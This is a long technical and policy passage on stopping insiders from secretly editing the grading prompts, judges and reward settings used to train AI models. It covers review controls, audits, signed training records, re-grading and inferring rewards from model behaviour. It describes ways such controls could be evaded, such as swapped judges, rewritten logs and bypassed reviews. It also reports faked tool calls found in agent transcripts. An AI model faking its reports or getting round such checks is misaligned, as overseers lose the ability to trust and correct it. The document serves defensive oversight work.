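The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies follow and many companies borrow from. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which NIST updated in August 2025, covers the settings and operating procedures of computer systems in general, so it can reasonably apply to grading prompts. These controls matter most here:

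- Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its assigned tasks require.
- Separation of duties divides a sensitive job among several people, so that none of them can abuse it without help.
- Change control means deciding which changes need approval, reviewing them before they take effect and recording each decision.
- Dual authorisation, or two-person control, blocks a change until two qualified people approve it.

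According to the entry reproduced in *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, NIST recommends dual authorisation to reduce the risk from insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide which components need two approvals. A developer could follow NIST's guidance and still let one person edit a grading prompt, because nobody had included grading prompts among those components.

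The rules for source code are more specific. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for preventing software tampering. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of control over code changes. The top-level controls apply to protected branches, which are lines of development that accept changes only under set rules.

| Level | Requirement | Effect on an edited grading prompt |
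|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep files in a version control system | Staff can compare the old and new text |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record who changed what | Investigators can trace the edit to an account |
| 3 | Have the system enforce the organisation's own rules | The author cannot skip a required check |
| 4 | Have two trusted people review every change to a protected branch | The author cannot make the change alone |

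Only level 4 guarantees that a second person sees the edit before it takes effect.

RAND, a US research organisation, published a 2024 report on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It set out five levels of security, based on the kind of attacker each could withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied a similar scale to the techniques behind AI systems in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Insider-threat programmes begin at level 3 of their scale, which they think a company could probably reach while still operating like an ordinary business. Both reports are mainly about theft, but someone can edit a rubric without taking anything out of the company, so a system that watches for stolen files would miss the edit.

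Some protections against theft could make tampering easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' higher levels depend on compartmentalisation, which limits how many people can see each piece of work. This reduces the number of people who could leak a grading prompt, but also the number who would notice an odd change in it. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge a similar problem with the filters that screen training data, where compartmentalisation concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the filters work.

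Banerjee and Aarne want RAND's levels to include protections against tampering. Their version of level 3 would defend against disgruntled employees, and against groups of about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million to spend. Level 5 would defend against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.

Outsiders can only guess which level each company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but said this was not publicly stated anywhere. The estimate was about protecting model weights, so it is only weak evidence of how well laboratories protect their grading prompts.

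### One edit, from draft to training run

Suppose a researcher wants to reword the criterion on directness in a rubric for health questions. They start on an experimental branch, which SLSA allows an organisation to leave unprotected. Under least privilege, the researcher's account can write to this branch but not to the protected branch or the settings of a live run. This prevents the researcher, or anyone who has stolen their password, from changing the live text directly.

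The researcher submits the new wording for review to move it to the protected branch. SLSA requires two trusted people to agree, but the author can be one of them, so only one other person has to approve the change. If the author changes a sentence during the review, the reviewer must approve the final version too. Approval also covers only one context, so a rubric approved for a research project would need another review before anyone used it in a different branch.

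SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two humans must review any change that an AI agent submits. If the agent counted as one of the two, one engineer could tell it to write an edit and then be the only human to approve it. SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent could meet that condition and still write whatever one engineer asked for, so developers should not give agents this exemption for grading prompts.

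Under separation of duties, someone other than the prompt's author would start the training run after approval, or a launch program would start it, loading prompts only from the protected branch. The program can compare the prompt's hash, a short code computed from its text, with the approved version's hash. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model's weights are hard to check this way during training because they change constantly. A grading prompt is easy to check because it should stay the same unless someone approves a new version. If it changes without approval, the NIST catalogue suggests automatic responses such as halting the system or alerting staff.

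These controls work only if staff cannot skip them. xAI had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and someone bypassed it. At SLSA's top two levels, the system that stores the files enforces the rules, so engineers cannot ignore them.

Training jobs also fail at night, when a second approver may be asleep. A developer could let the on-call engineer pause the run or restore the last approved prompt without a second approver, but still require one for any new wording. NIST advises keeping earlier configurations partly so that they can be restored. Pausing a training run wastes expensive computing time but, unlike a hospital system outage, does not put anyone at risk. Someone should still review the emergency change the next day, because the engineer could restore the wrong version by mistake.

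### Settings outside the reviewed file

Protecting the grading prompt file is of little use if someone can change the rewards through other settings, so each setting below needs the same approval as the prompt's text.

| Setting | How it can change the rewards | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time overrides | A value supplied at launch replaces the approved text | The launch program rejects overrides in release runs |
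| Judge routing | The approved rubric grades different questions, or fewer of them | Reviewers treat a new use of a rubric as a new context |
| Reward weights | An approved criterion counts for more or less | The weights are in the same protected file as the criteria |
| Judge model | A different model applies the same text differently | The launch program checks the judge's hash, and a new version needs fresh tests |

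Routing and weights are easy to overlook because they can look like technical settings. If the confidence threshold in Lee and colleagues' set-up changed from 93% to 80%, many of the verdicts would come from a different model, but a reviewer would see no new wording to object to.

A swapped judge is harder to spot, because the grading prompt still matches the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a similar attack on finished models, in which someone replaces the approved weights with a poisoned copy. They recommend signing each saved version and checking where it came from at every stage. A developer can do the same with a judge it runs on its own computers. If an outside company hosts the judge, the developer cannot inspect the weights and may not know when they change.

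Banerjee and Aarne suggest another test for data filters, canary testing, in which staff plant known malicious samples to see whether the filters still catch them. This would also work for judges if staff mixed in some answers whose scores they already knew. If those scores changed, something in the grading process would have changed, whether it was the prompt, the judge or an override. Routing and weights would need separate canaries, checked against the final reward. The canary answers would also have to stay secret, or an insider could keep their scores the same.

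### Testing what an edit does

The reviewer in this process still has to decide whether the new wording is good. NIST expects the two approvers to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. Reading a rubric edit may not be enough to judge it, since the human raters in Ding and colleagues' study preferred the harmful edits to the originals. More readers might not help much, because they would all see the same persuasive text.

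A behavioural review compares the judge's verdicts with the old and new wording. This fits the NIST catalogue, which recommends trying out changes in a separate test environment and looking for flaws and "intentional malice" before they go live. For a grading prompt, the review could have four steps:

1. Someone other than the author collects questions with two answers each. They should resemble the questions the judge will grade in training and cover sensitive subjects, such as politics, health, named companies and the developer itself.
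2. The judge picks the better answer in every pair with the old wording and again with the new.
3. It also repeats the test with the old wording, to show how often its verdicts change by chance.
4. People read every pair on which the verdict flipped, and decide whether the new verdict is better and whether it fits the author's stated purpose.

The author must not see the cases, or they could keep rewording the edit until it passed. The cases also need to match the training questions closely, because even a second benchmark that the search had not used failed to expose Ding and colleagues' most harmful edit. Telling the author which verdicts flipped can also reveal what the cases contain, so the developer then needs new cases for each revision to test it fairly.

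If an edit flips a share p of verdicts on a subject, the chance of seeing at least one flip in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an edit flips 1% of verdicts, testing it on 300 cases gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. Testing 300 cases in each of 20 subjects would take 6,000 cases and, with the repeat run, 18,000 verdicts. With a judge as cheap as the one Lee and colleagues used, that would cost less than a dollar.

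Staff time is likely to be a bigger expense. In the study of repeated verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.2% of its verdicts between identical runs, which would produce about 12 chance flips in 6,000 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed at least 5%, which would produce at least 300. Running each version of the prompt several times and comparing the majority verdicts would remove many of these flips.

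A behavioural review needs far fewer human labels than an ordinary accuracy test. If two versions of a grading prompt agree on 920 of 1,000 pairs, those pairs cannot affect the difference between the two versions' accuracy, so people need to label only the other 80. In Ding and colleagues' largest result, a reviewer reading the flipped verdicts would have found that a large majority went against the human labels.

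The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. Suppose 40 verdicts flip on questions that mention a certain company, and 32 of them now favour it. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance that 32 or more would favour the company would be less than one in 10,000. The author might still have made the edit in good faith, for example if the old rubric had been unfair to the company, but should have to explain it.

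Judges that give scores need a slightly different test, because training depends on how the answers to one question compare. A flip would mean that two of those answers had swapped places in the ranking. Reviewers should also check the unrounded scores, since a pipeline like Apertus's can pass on changes too small to affect the printed digit.

Ding and colleagues did not test a safeguard that compares verdicts one by one, so their study does not show how well this method would work against a determined author. It would probably be good at finding broad biases, which affect many verdicts, and poor at finding a rule about a subject that the test cases left out.

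### Research without constant approvals

Researchers try out new grading prompts all the time, and many would object to waiting for approval. A team might test dozens of wordings in a week and abandon nearly all of them. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many security measures reduce productivity enough to deter companies, and they call for research into making these measures easier to use.

Current standards already allow for a compromise. SLSA lets an organisation protect its main and release branches while leaving experimental ones open. NIST notes that development and test settings need more flexibility than those of a live system, and advises managing them separately. Researchers could likewise change grading prompts freely in experiments, but would need an approved prompt for any run that might lead to a released model. The researcher who tested dozens of wordings would submit for approval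 only the one that worked.

The weak point is that a team may find an experimental model better than expected and decide to continue training it for release. The model would then keep whatever it had learned from unreviewed prompts. What one model learned can also pass to the next when its answers become training examples, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

A developer could close this gap by labelling every model and dataset that came from an unapproved prompt and keeping them out of release runs. To use one later, the team could either put the unapproved prompt through a behavioural review or repeat the training with an approved prompt. Repeating the training costs more, but it doesn't depend on the review catching everything.

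### People who can approve their own changes

Some people have the authority to bypass a two-person rule. Under SLSA, for example, administrators can change security policies for a whole organisation. An administrator could turn off the review requirement, edit a grading prompt alone, and then turn the requirement back on. SLSA treats this as a lapse, so the organisation can claim continuous protection only from a later version onward. Anyone who checked could see the lapse, but by then the edit might have shaped a model. A safer rule would require a second person to approve turning off the review.

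Executives are a harder problem, because they may be able to choose the reviewers, and a junior engineer may not want to refuse a chief executive's request. Banerjee and Aarne expect executives to be most tempted after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when a chief executive with a model secretly loyal to them could influence policy and public debate. They compare the risk to the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen, where they think people held power without accountability.

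Volkswagen's fraud is the closest parallel. The company installed software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests, and the deception lasted for years even though several employees knew about it. Requiring more people to take part in a decision therefore gives limited protection if they all answer to the same boss.

Executives also have a legitimate role in deciding how a model should behave, so barring them from any say in grading criteria would make little sense. A more practical rule would require at least one approver who doesn't report to the person requesting the change, and automatic notice to the board whenever someone overrides an objection. An executive could then still get the change made, but could not easily keep it secret.

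### Internal and outside auditors

An internal audit team can tell the board whether these rules work in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and can examine safeguards at three levels. Model-level audits cover what a model does, system-level audits cover controls such as access and logging, and governance-level audits cover decisions such as releases and overrides.

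Checks on grading prompts belong mostly to the last two groups, which Gomez and colleagues rate as cheaper than model-level audits and slower to go out of date. An auditor could pick several recent release runs and ask who approved each grading prompt, without understanding how the model was trained. Timing could be more of a problem, because Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit might not catch a bad edit until two or three more models had been released.

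Keeping reviewers independent is also difficult, especially at companies where a founder is still in charge. An in-house team can see sensitive files with less risk of leaks, but its members' careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers currently cover how the companies are run. Most outside checks test a model for specific dangers or certify general security practices, and neither kind would necessarily cover who can edit a rubric.

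Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to go further. They signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, and in December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). They must also have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

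Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is not binding, and Faisal notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline. Its value for grading prompts will depend on whether the January standards cover changes to training. If they do, auditors could check approvals and test the controls themselves, but if the standards cover only the testing of finished models, an auditor may never ask who can change a reward.

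A company could test these checks by submitting a harmful but plausible edit and seeing whether anyone stops it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises like this for AI companies, with government teams attacking the infrastructure and specialist firms attacking the training process. They base the idea on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which US government hackers used publicly available tools and found serious weaknesses in military networks. They would run the attacks on copies of training systems, because damage to a real run could cost millions of dollars.

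Government involvement creates its own conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch has a motive to find models that favour a company or a foreign state, but not models that favour itself. The executive branch also has power over AI companies through contracts, export licences and competition law. The foundation wants Congress to set up an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Such an evaluator would help most if officials had pressed a company to change its criteria, since the company's own auditors might be reluctant to report the pressure.

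### Legal duties and public disclosure

The law treats insiders mainly as a threat to model weights. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It is unclear whether this duty covers an edited rubric, because the rubric changes the weights through a training run that the company approved.

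The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also lists insiders among the threats that signatories' security measures should address. Gomez and colleagues highlight its eighth commitment, which requires companies to make someone responsible for checking how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The code lets each company decide what form those checks take. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order on AI and security draws attention to insider-risk controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). However, the law firm describes the order's opportunities to work with federal agencies as voluntary.

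SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These protections could help when an executive orders a secret change, because the staff who carry it out know about it. They would do little against someone who acts alone, since nobody else would know about the change. The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a rubric that favours one company's products would probably not qualify.

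Outsiders can compare a model with its developer's published constitution. But a constitution is usually much more general than the rubrics based on it, so a small change to a rubric may not clearly contradict the published text.

The Apertus team went beyond publishing a constitution and published its entire grading prompt, so anyone can see what the judge was supposed to receive. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but these instruct the deployed chatbot and do not set the criteria used in training. Publishing either type of prompt does not prove which text a training run used.

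Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers should be able to prove to users that they trained a model with a particular constitution. They call this model spec attestation. For a model trained on a judge's scores, the proof would also need to cover the rubrics, reward weights, routing and judge version, because a change to any of them could alter the model even if the constitution stayed the same.

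## Recording which instructions produced which rewards

To prove which criteria shaped a model, a developer needs records made during training. A version control system provides some of these records by keeping the history of the grading prompt file. But it doesn't show what text the judge received at each step, and the rewards depend on that text.

### Gaps in a file's history

The prompt file is usually a template. Before each verdict, software inserts the question, the answer and sometimes a rubric for that question. A setting supplied at launch can replace part of the template, or a bug can cut off the end. A run that loaded the file on Monday may keep using that version after someone corrects the file on Wednesday. The file's history would look normal in all these cases.

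Some rubrics never appear in a reviewed file. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model for long research tasks using criteria that software generated during training by comparing the model's answers. One criterion penalised answering in Python code, which the fixed rubric had not mentioned. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a model writes the rubrics and learns alongside the policy, so the same question could get different criteria later in the run.

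Attackers have exploited a similar gap in ordinary software, in ways that a review of the source code would not have revealed. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA lists, intruders compromised the system that turned source code into finished programs and added malicious behaviour each time it ran. In another case, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from its stated source code.

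SLSA's rules for build records warn that when software converts settings into another form before use, a checker cannot easily match the result to the reviewed file. SLSA recommends that the build system read the reviewed file directly and record its hash. It also suggests keeping a hash of the final settings, after all conversions. For a judge, the final settings correspond to the assembled grading prompt.

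### What to record for each verdict

Provenance is a record of how something was made. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a list of ingredients, which shows only what a product contains. A model's ingredients list might name the approved rubric, but its provenance would show whether the judge used it.

| Item to record | Problem if it is missing |
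|---|---|
| Assembled grading prompt and its hash | Nobody can tell which criteria the judge applied |
| Judge version | A replacement judge looks the same as the approved one |
| Judge software, sampling settings and random seed | A repeat may give a different verdict for technical reasons |
| Answer graded and training step | Nobody can grade the answer again or tell which update it affected |
| Judge's full output and the verdict extracted from it | A mistake in reading the output looks like a real verdict |
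| Reward weights and final reward | A change made after the verdict goes unnoticed |
| People or AI agents who wrote, approved and launched the settings | Investigators cannot trace the change |

The technical settings can matter as much as the wording. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, changing one setting at a time. Raising the limit on answer length from 8 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the short limit had cut off answers before the model reached a result. When the answers were kept fixed and only the rule for extracting the final number changed, measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict depends on the same two settings, although these tests measured problem solving rather than judging.

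Proposals for recording AI training do not yet cover judges explicitly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of information to record: data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and run times and logs. A developer could include the grading prompt under code, which covers configuration files, but someone working through the list would not notice if the prompt were missing. Such omissions are common in ordinary software too. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects.

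When an AI agent edits a prompt, an account name is not enough to identify who was responsible. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that an ordinary change history does not show which model an agent used, which tools it called or whether anyone was accountable. Their design links each change to the agent's session logs and a named owner, but the paper reports no results from using it. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software.

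They also advise keeping those logs out of the agent's reach. One reason is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined.

### Checking the text with hashes

A cryptographic hash has the same length however long the text is. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. No one has publicly shown how to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 code, so in practice, if two codes match, the texts are identical.

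An assembled grading prompt contains the answer to be graded, so almost every one has a different hash. To check a prompt, a program therefore has to rebuild it by inserting the stored question and answer into the approved template. The program then hashes the result and compares it with the hash recorded when the judge received the prompt. If the wording differed at all, the hashes will not match, even if the verdict stayed the same.

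This check doesn't need the judge, so it takes little enough computation to run on every answer. In minutes, an ordinary computer could check the roughly 727,000 answers that the Apertus charter judge scored. If a model writes the rubrics, the program would use the stored rubric for each question and separately check the instructions given to the rubric writer.

A mismatch shows that the text changed but not whether the change mattered. A stray space and a reversed criterion both cause a mismatch, so investigators also need the stored text.

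### Making later changes visible

Someone who altered a grading prompt might also try to alter the record of it. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once drives for training data, and these would suit grading records too.

A hash chain makes changes visible even if someone gets around the storage controls. The hash of each entry covers both its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

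hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes record 500, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Git, the most widely used version control system, works similarly. SLSA notes that removing one revision from Git's history requires new identifiers for all the revisions built on it.

But a person who controls the log could change record 500 and recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, the logging system can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor. A rewritten log would not produce the hash that the auditor holds. If the system sends a hash every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite a record more than an hour old.

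*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording hashes of training data in an append-only log before training starts. A developer could do the same with its approved grading prompts. It could publish the hashes without revealing the prompts, because nobody can work out a long text from its hash.

The log could also be incomplete. A simple check is to compare the number of recorded verdicts with the number of rewards that training used.

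### Signing the record

A hash does not show who is vouching for a record. A signed attestation is a statement that a particular person or system has signed with a cryptographic key. For a grading record, the process could work like this:

1. The recording system writes a statement that lists the hashes of the graded answers, the prompts, the judge and the settings.
2. It signs the statement with a private key that only it holds.
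3. A checking program uses the matching public key to confirm the signature. If anyone has changed the statement since, this check fails.
4. The program then confirms that the signer is authorised and that the hashes match the approved versions.

A developer could sign one list of verdict hashes for each training step instead of signing every verdict separately. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a similar method for models, which is to sign a single list of the hashes of all a model's files.

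Most of the tools already exist. The in-toto framework provides a standard format for attestations, SLSA defines what a build record should contain, and Sigstore links signing keys to people's existing identities. For finished models, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any size or format.

However, signing the finished model would not reveal a grading change. The signature shows that the weights have not changed since signing, but an altered rubric would have affected them before that. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. Even signing at the end of training is too late to detect a changed grading prompt, so the signed records have to cover the training run itself.

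A valid signature also does not make a statement true. Kainan and Hershman caution that a signature does not show whether the signer included every relevant fact. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that signed provenance does not automatically prove that someone with the right authority gave approval.

### Who should run the log

Hash chains and signatures protect a record only after someone has made it. If the person who edits the prompts also controls the recording software, they could make it log the approved text while the judge receives different text. The false entry would still have a valid signature and fit into the chain. No one should therefore be able to both edit the prompts and control the log.

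*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which engineers submit training jobs and the platform, not the engineer, signs the record. The platform signs all records with a single key, so anyone who obtained it could forge them. A developer using this design would have to keep the key away from everyone who works on grading prompts.

The recorder also needs to capture the text actually sent to the judge, which may differ from what the configuration file contains. Kainan and Hershman describe a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the model or tools it calls and records what passes through. A security team could run a similar proxy between the training job and the judge. The proxy would not record what the training code did with the verdict afterwards, so a separate program should recalculate a sample of rewards from the verdicts and approved weights.

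### Grading stored answers again

Re-grading can help when records are missing or when an outside supplier may have changed the judge, which hashes of the prompts cannot show. Investigators re-score a sample of stored training answers with the approved judge and grading prompt, then count how many verdicts differ from the originals.

Some verdicts will differ between runs by chance. Setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero and as few as 70% at temperature one. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in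 all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Investigators therefore need to know whether verdicts differ more often than they normally would. If p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the rate they want to be able to detect, the number of answers they need is approximately

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The first constant sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test for an increase. The second gives a 90% chance of detecting a real increase. The table applies the formula to hypothetical cases, except for the last figure, which comes from an exact calculation because the sample is so small.

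| Normal rate | Effect of the change | New rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Two more verdicts in 100 differ | 5% | 780 |
| 10% | Two more verdicts in 100 differ | 12% | 2,100 |
| 3% | One verdict in 1,000 reverses | 3.1% | 270,000 |
| 0.2% | One verdict in 1,000 reverses | 0.3% | 21,000 |
| 3% | One in 1,000 reverses, all on one subject sampled separately | 12.7% on that subject | 60 |

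A broad change is easy to detect, but random variation in the judge's verdicts can hide a rare one. In the third row, one answer in 1,000 always gets a different verdict and the verdicts on the other 999 still differ 3% of the time, so the total rate is 3.097%. Detecting that increase would take 270,000 answers, more than three times the 76,800 in a basic run in Lee and colleagues' study. Investigators would also need to know the normal rate very precisely. Even if they measured it on 10,000 answers, its standard error would be 0.17 percentage points, nearly twice the increase they were looking for.

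Sampling sensitive subjects separately makes a change much easier to detect. The last row assumes that the affected subject accounts for 1% of all questions, so the same change reverses 10% of the verdicts on it. Investigators who tested 20 subjects would need a stricter threshold for each, or they would get one false alarm on average. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% would take about 110 answers per subject, or 2,200 in total. But this works only if they include the affected subject, whereas comparing hashes catches any change to the text.

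Re-grading costs little with a cheap judge model. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading the 12,800 answers from 50 training steps with a Gemini model cost about $12. At that price, grading 2,200 answers would cost about $2, and 270,000 about $250. A large judge that reasons at length would cost much more.

If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same input, a single difference would justify an investigation. Checking about 2,300 answers would then give a 90% chance of catching a change that affects one verdict in 1,000. *EigenAI* (2026) shows that this consistency is possible. In its tests, a language model ran 10,000 times on two machines with the same type of processor, and repeated runs matched exactly. A different type of processor produced tiny numerical differences, and Verma found that changing one internal component of the software altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.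 The developer would therefore have to keep the same hardware and software for later checks.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates small numerical differences while comparing each token in a model's output with the prediction of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. It could detect a compressed version of the model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The method could help reveal a substituted judge if the developer has a trusted copy. A judge like the one for Apertus prints only a single digit per verdict, so investigators would have to combine hundreds of verdicts.

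### When records are not enough

Grading records take up much less storage than saved model weights. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving a model's weights and other data at every step would create major bottlenecks. By contrast, if each Apertus record took up 10 kilobytes, all 727,000 would need about 7 gigabytes, while a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Long transcripts of agents at work would need more space, but the developer could store each one once and refer to it by its hash.

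Losing access to the judge is harder to deal with. *Pinned and Still Unstable* omitted a planned comparison involving an older Gemini model because the cloud platform withdrew the model during the research. The *Autorubric* experiment used a preview version of a commercial model, which its supplier could also withdraw. A developer that relies on an outside judge should re-grade answers during training. If the judge is an open model, the developer can save the weights and repeat the grading years later.

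Records also don't help if the baseline was wrong from the start. If an insider introduced a bias before the company approved its first grading prompt, or if the approved judge was already corrupt, the hashes would match and re-grading would reproduce the biased verdicts. To find such a problem, the company would have to compare the verdicts with an independent standard, such as human labels or its published constitution.

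Finally, a log is of little use if nobody checks it. Kainan and Hershman's design blocks a release when a record is missing, and a developer could apply the same rule to training runs. A hash mismatch is a good reason to pause a run automatically because it never results from the judge's random variation. Re-grading needs more judgement because, at a 5% threshold, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year. A person should therefore examine the differing verdicts before stopping the run.

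## Inferring the grading criteria from the trained model

If the grading records are missing, or an insider controlled them, investigators still have the trained model and often a copy saved before the suspect stage of training. Comparing the two can often show that the model's behaviour changed. The comparison can narrow down the cause but seldom establish whether the grading criteria were responsible, and it cannot show who changed them.

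### From probabilities back to rewards

Many training methods reward good answers but penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. For a question x, they look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

As in the DPO formula, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers y. It grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

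At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The reward minus β · log(π / π₀) must therefore be the same for every answer to the question. Solving for π gives the formula from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when investigators compare two answers, A and B:

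r(A) − r(B) = β · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Suppose β is 0.1 and answers A and B each had a probability of 0.2 before training. After training, A has a probability of 0.5 and B has 0.1. The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.2 is 0.92 and that of 0.1/0.2 is −0.69, a difference of 1.61. Multiplying this difference by β shows that A earned about 0.16 more reward than B.

The investigators can now grade both answers with the approved rubric. Suppose A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on those scores would have left A about 37% as likely as B, but in the trained model A is five times as likely as B. One such pair proves little, but if thousands of pairs showed the same mismatch, mostly on one subject, the investigators would have good reason to suspect the rewards for that subject.

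Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, so each has a tiny probability. The calculation still works, because an answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. But the investigators need the weights of both models, or an interface that reports token probabilities.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training reached the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. If the run in the example had ended when A reached 0.3 and B had fallen to 0.17, the formula would have given a difference of 0.06, about a third of the true figure. Progress varies from question to question, so no single factor would correct the error.

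The investigators also need the right value of β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices alone reveal a reward only relative to a scale such as β. If β was really 0.05, A still earned more than B, but its advantage was 0.08. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, the scale also changes from one question to the next.

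Choosing the wrong earlier checkpoint can hide an edit completely. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) points out that one generally cannot separate an unknown starting policy from the reward by observing behaviour. In the example, a checkpoint saved after the edit might already give A 0.5 and B 0.1, and the formula would then show no difference in reward.

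Some runs have no penalty. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) set β to zero when training with ground-truth rewards and to 0.01 when training with random rewards. With β at zero, the formula gives zero for every pair. According to the study, its penalty term also does not necessarily pull the policy back towards the starting model, so the formula may not apply even when the configuration file lists a positive β.

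When a run combines several rewards, the formula recovers only their total. If the investigators trust the other rewards, they can recalculate them for each answer, subtract them and examine what remains. *PoEM* (2026) suggests another approach. It takes several models trained from the same starting point, each on a different reward, and predicts the result of training on a weighted mixture of those rewards. It can also estimate the mixture's weights and check whether the existing models cover a new reward. A developer could apply this to a suspect model, using small models trained on each approved reward. A poor fit would suggest that something else had influenced the training, though stopping early could also cause one.

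Training on some questions also affects the model's answers to others, which the formula does not account for. In OpenAI's case, mentions of goblins became more common even in conversations where the Nerdy reward did not apply. For those conversations, the formula would indicate a reward for goblins that nobody had given.

A model's probabilities are also not always a good guide to answers unlike those in its training. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rewards calculated from a model's probabilities with those from a separate scoring layer. The rewards based on probabilities depended more on superficial features of the wording and were less accurate on new kinds of data. Two paraphrases could therefore appear to have earned different rewards, so the investigators should average over many pairs.

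### Different criteria with the same result

Even after a perfect run with a known β, investigators could not detect extra points that a judge gave equally to every answer to a question. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards produce the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the question, so these extra points do not change the model either.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that several rewards can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. They consider the evidence good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit it lead to the same result for that purpose.

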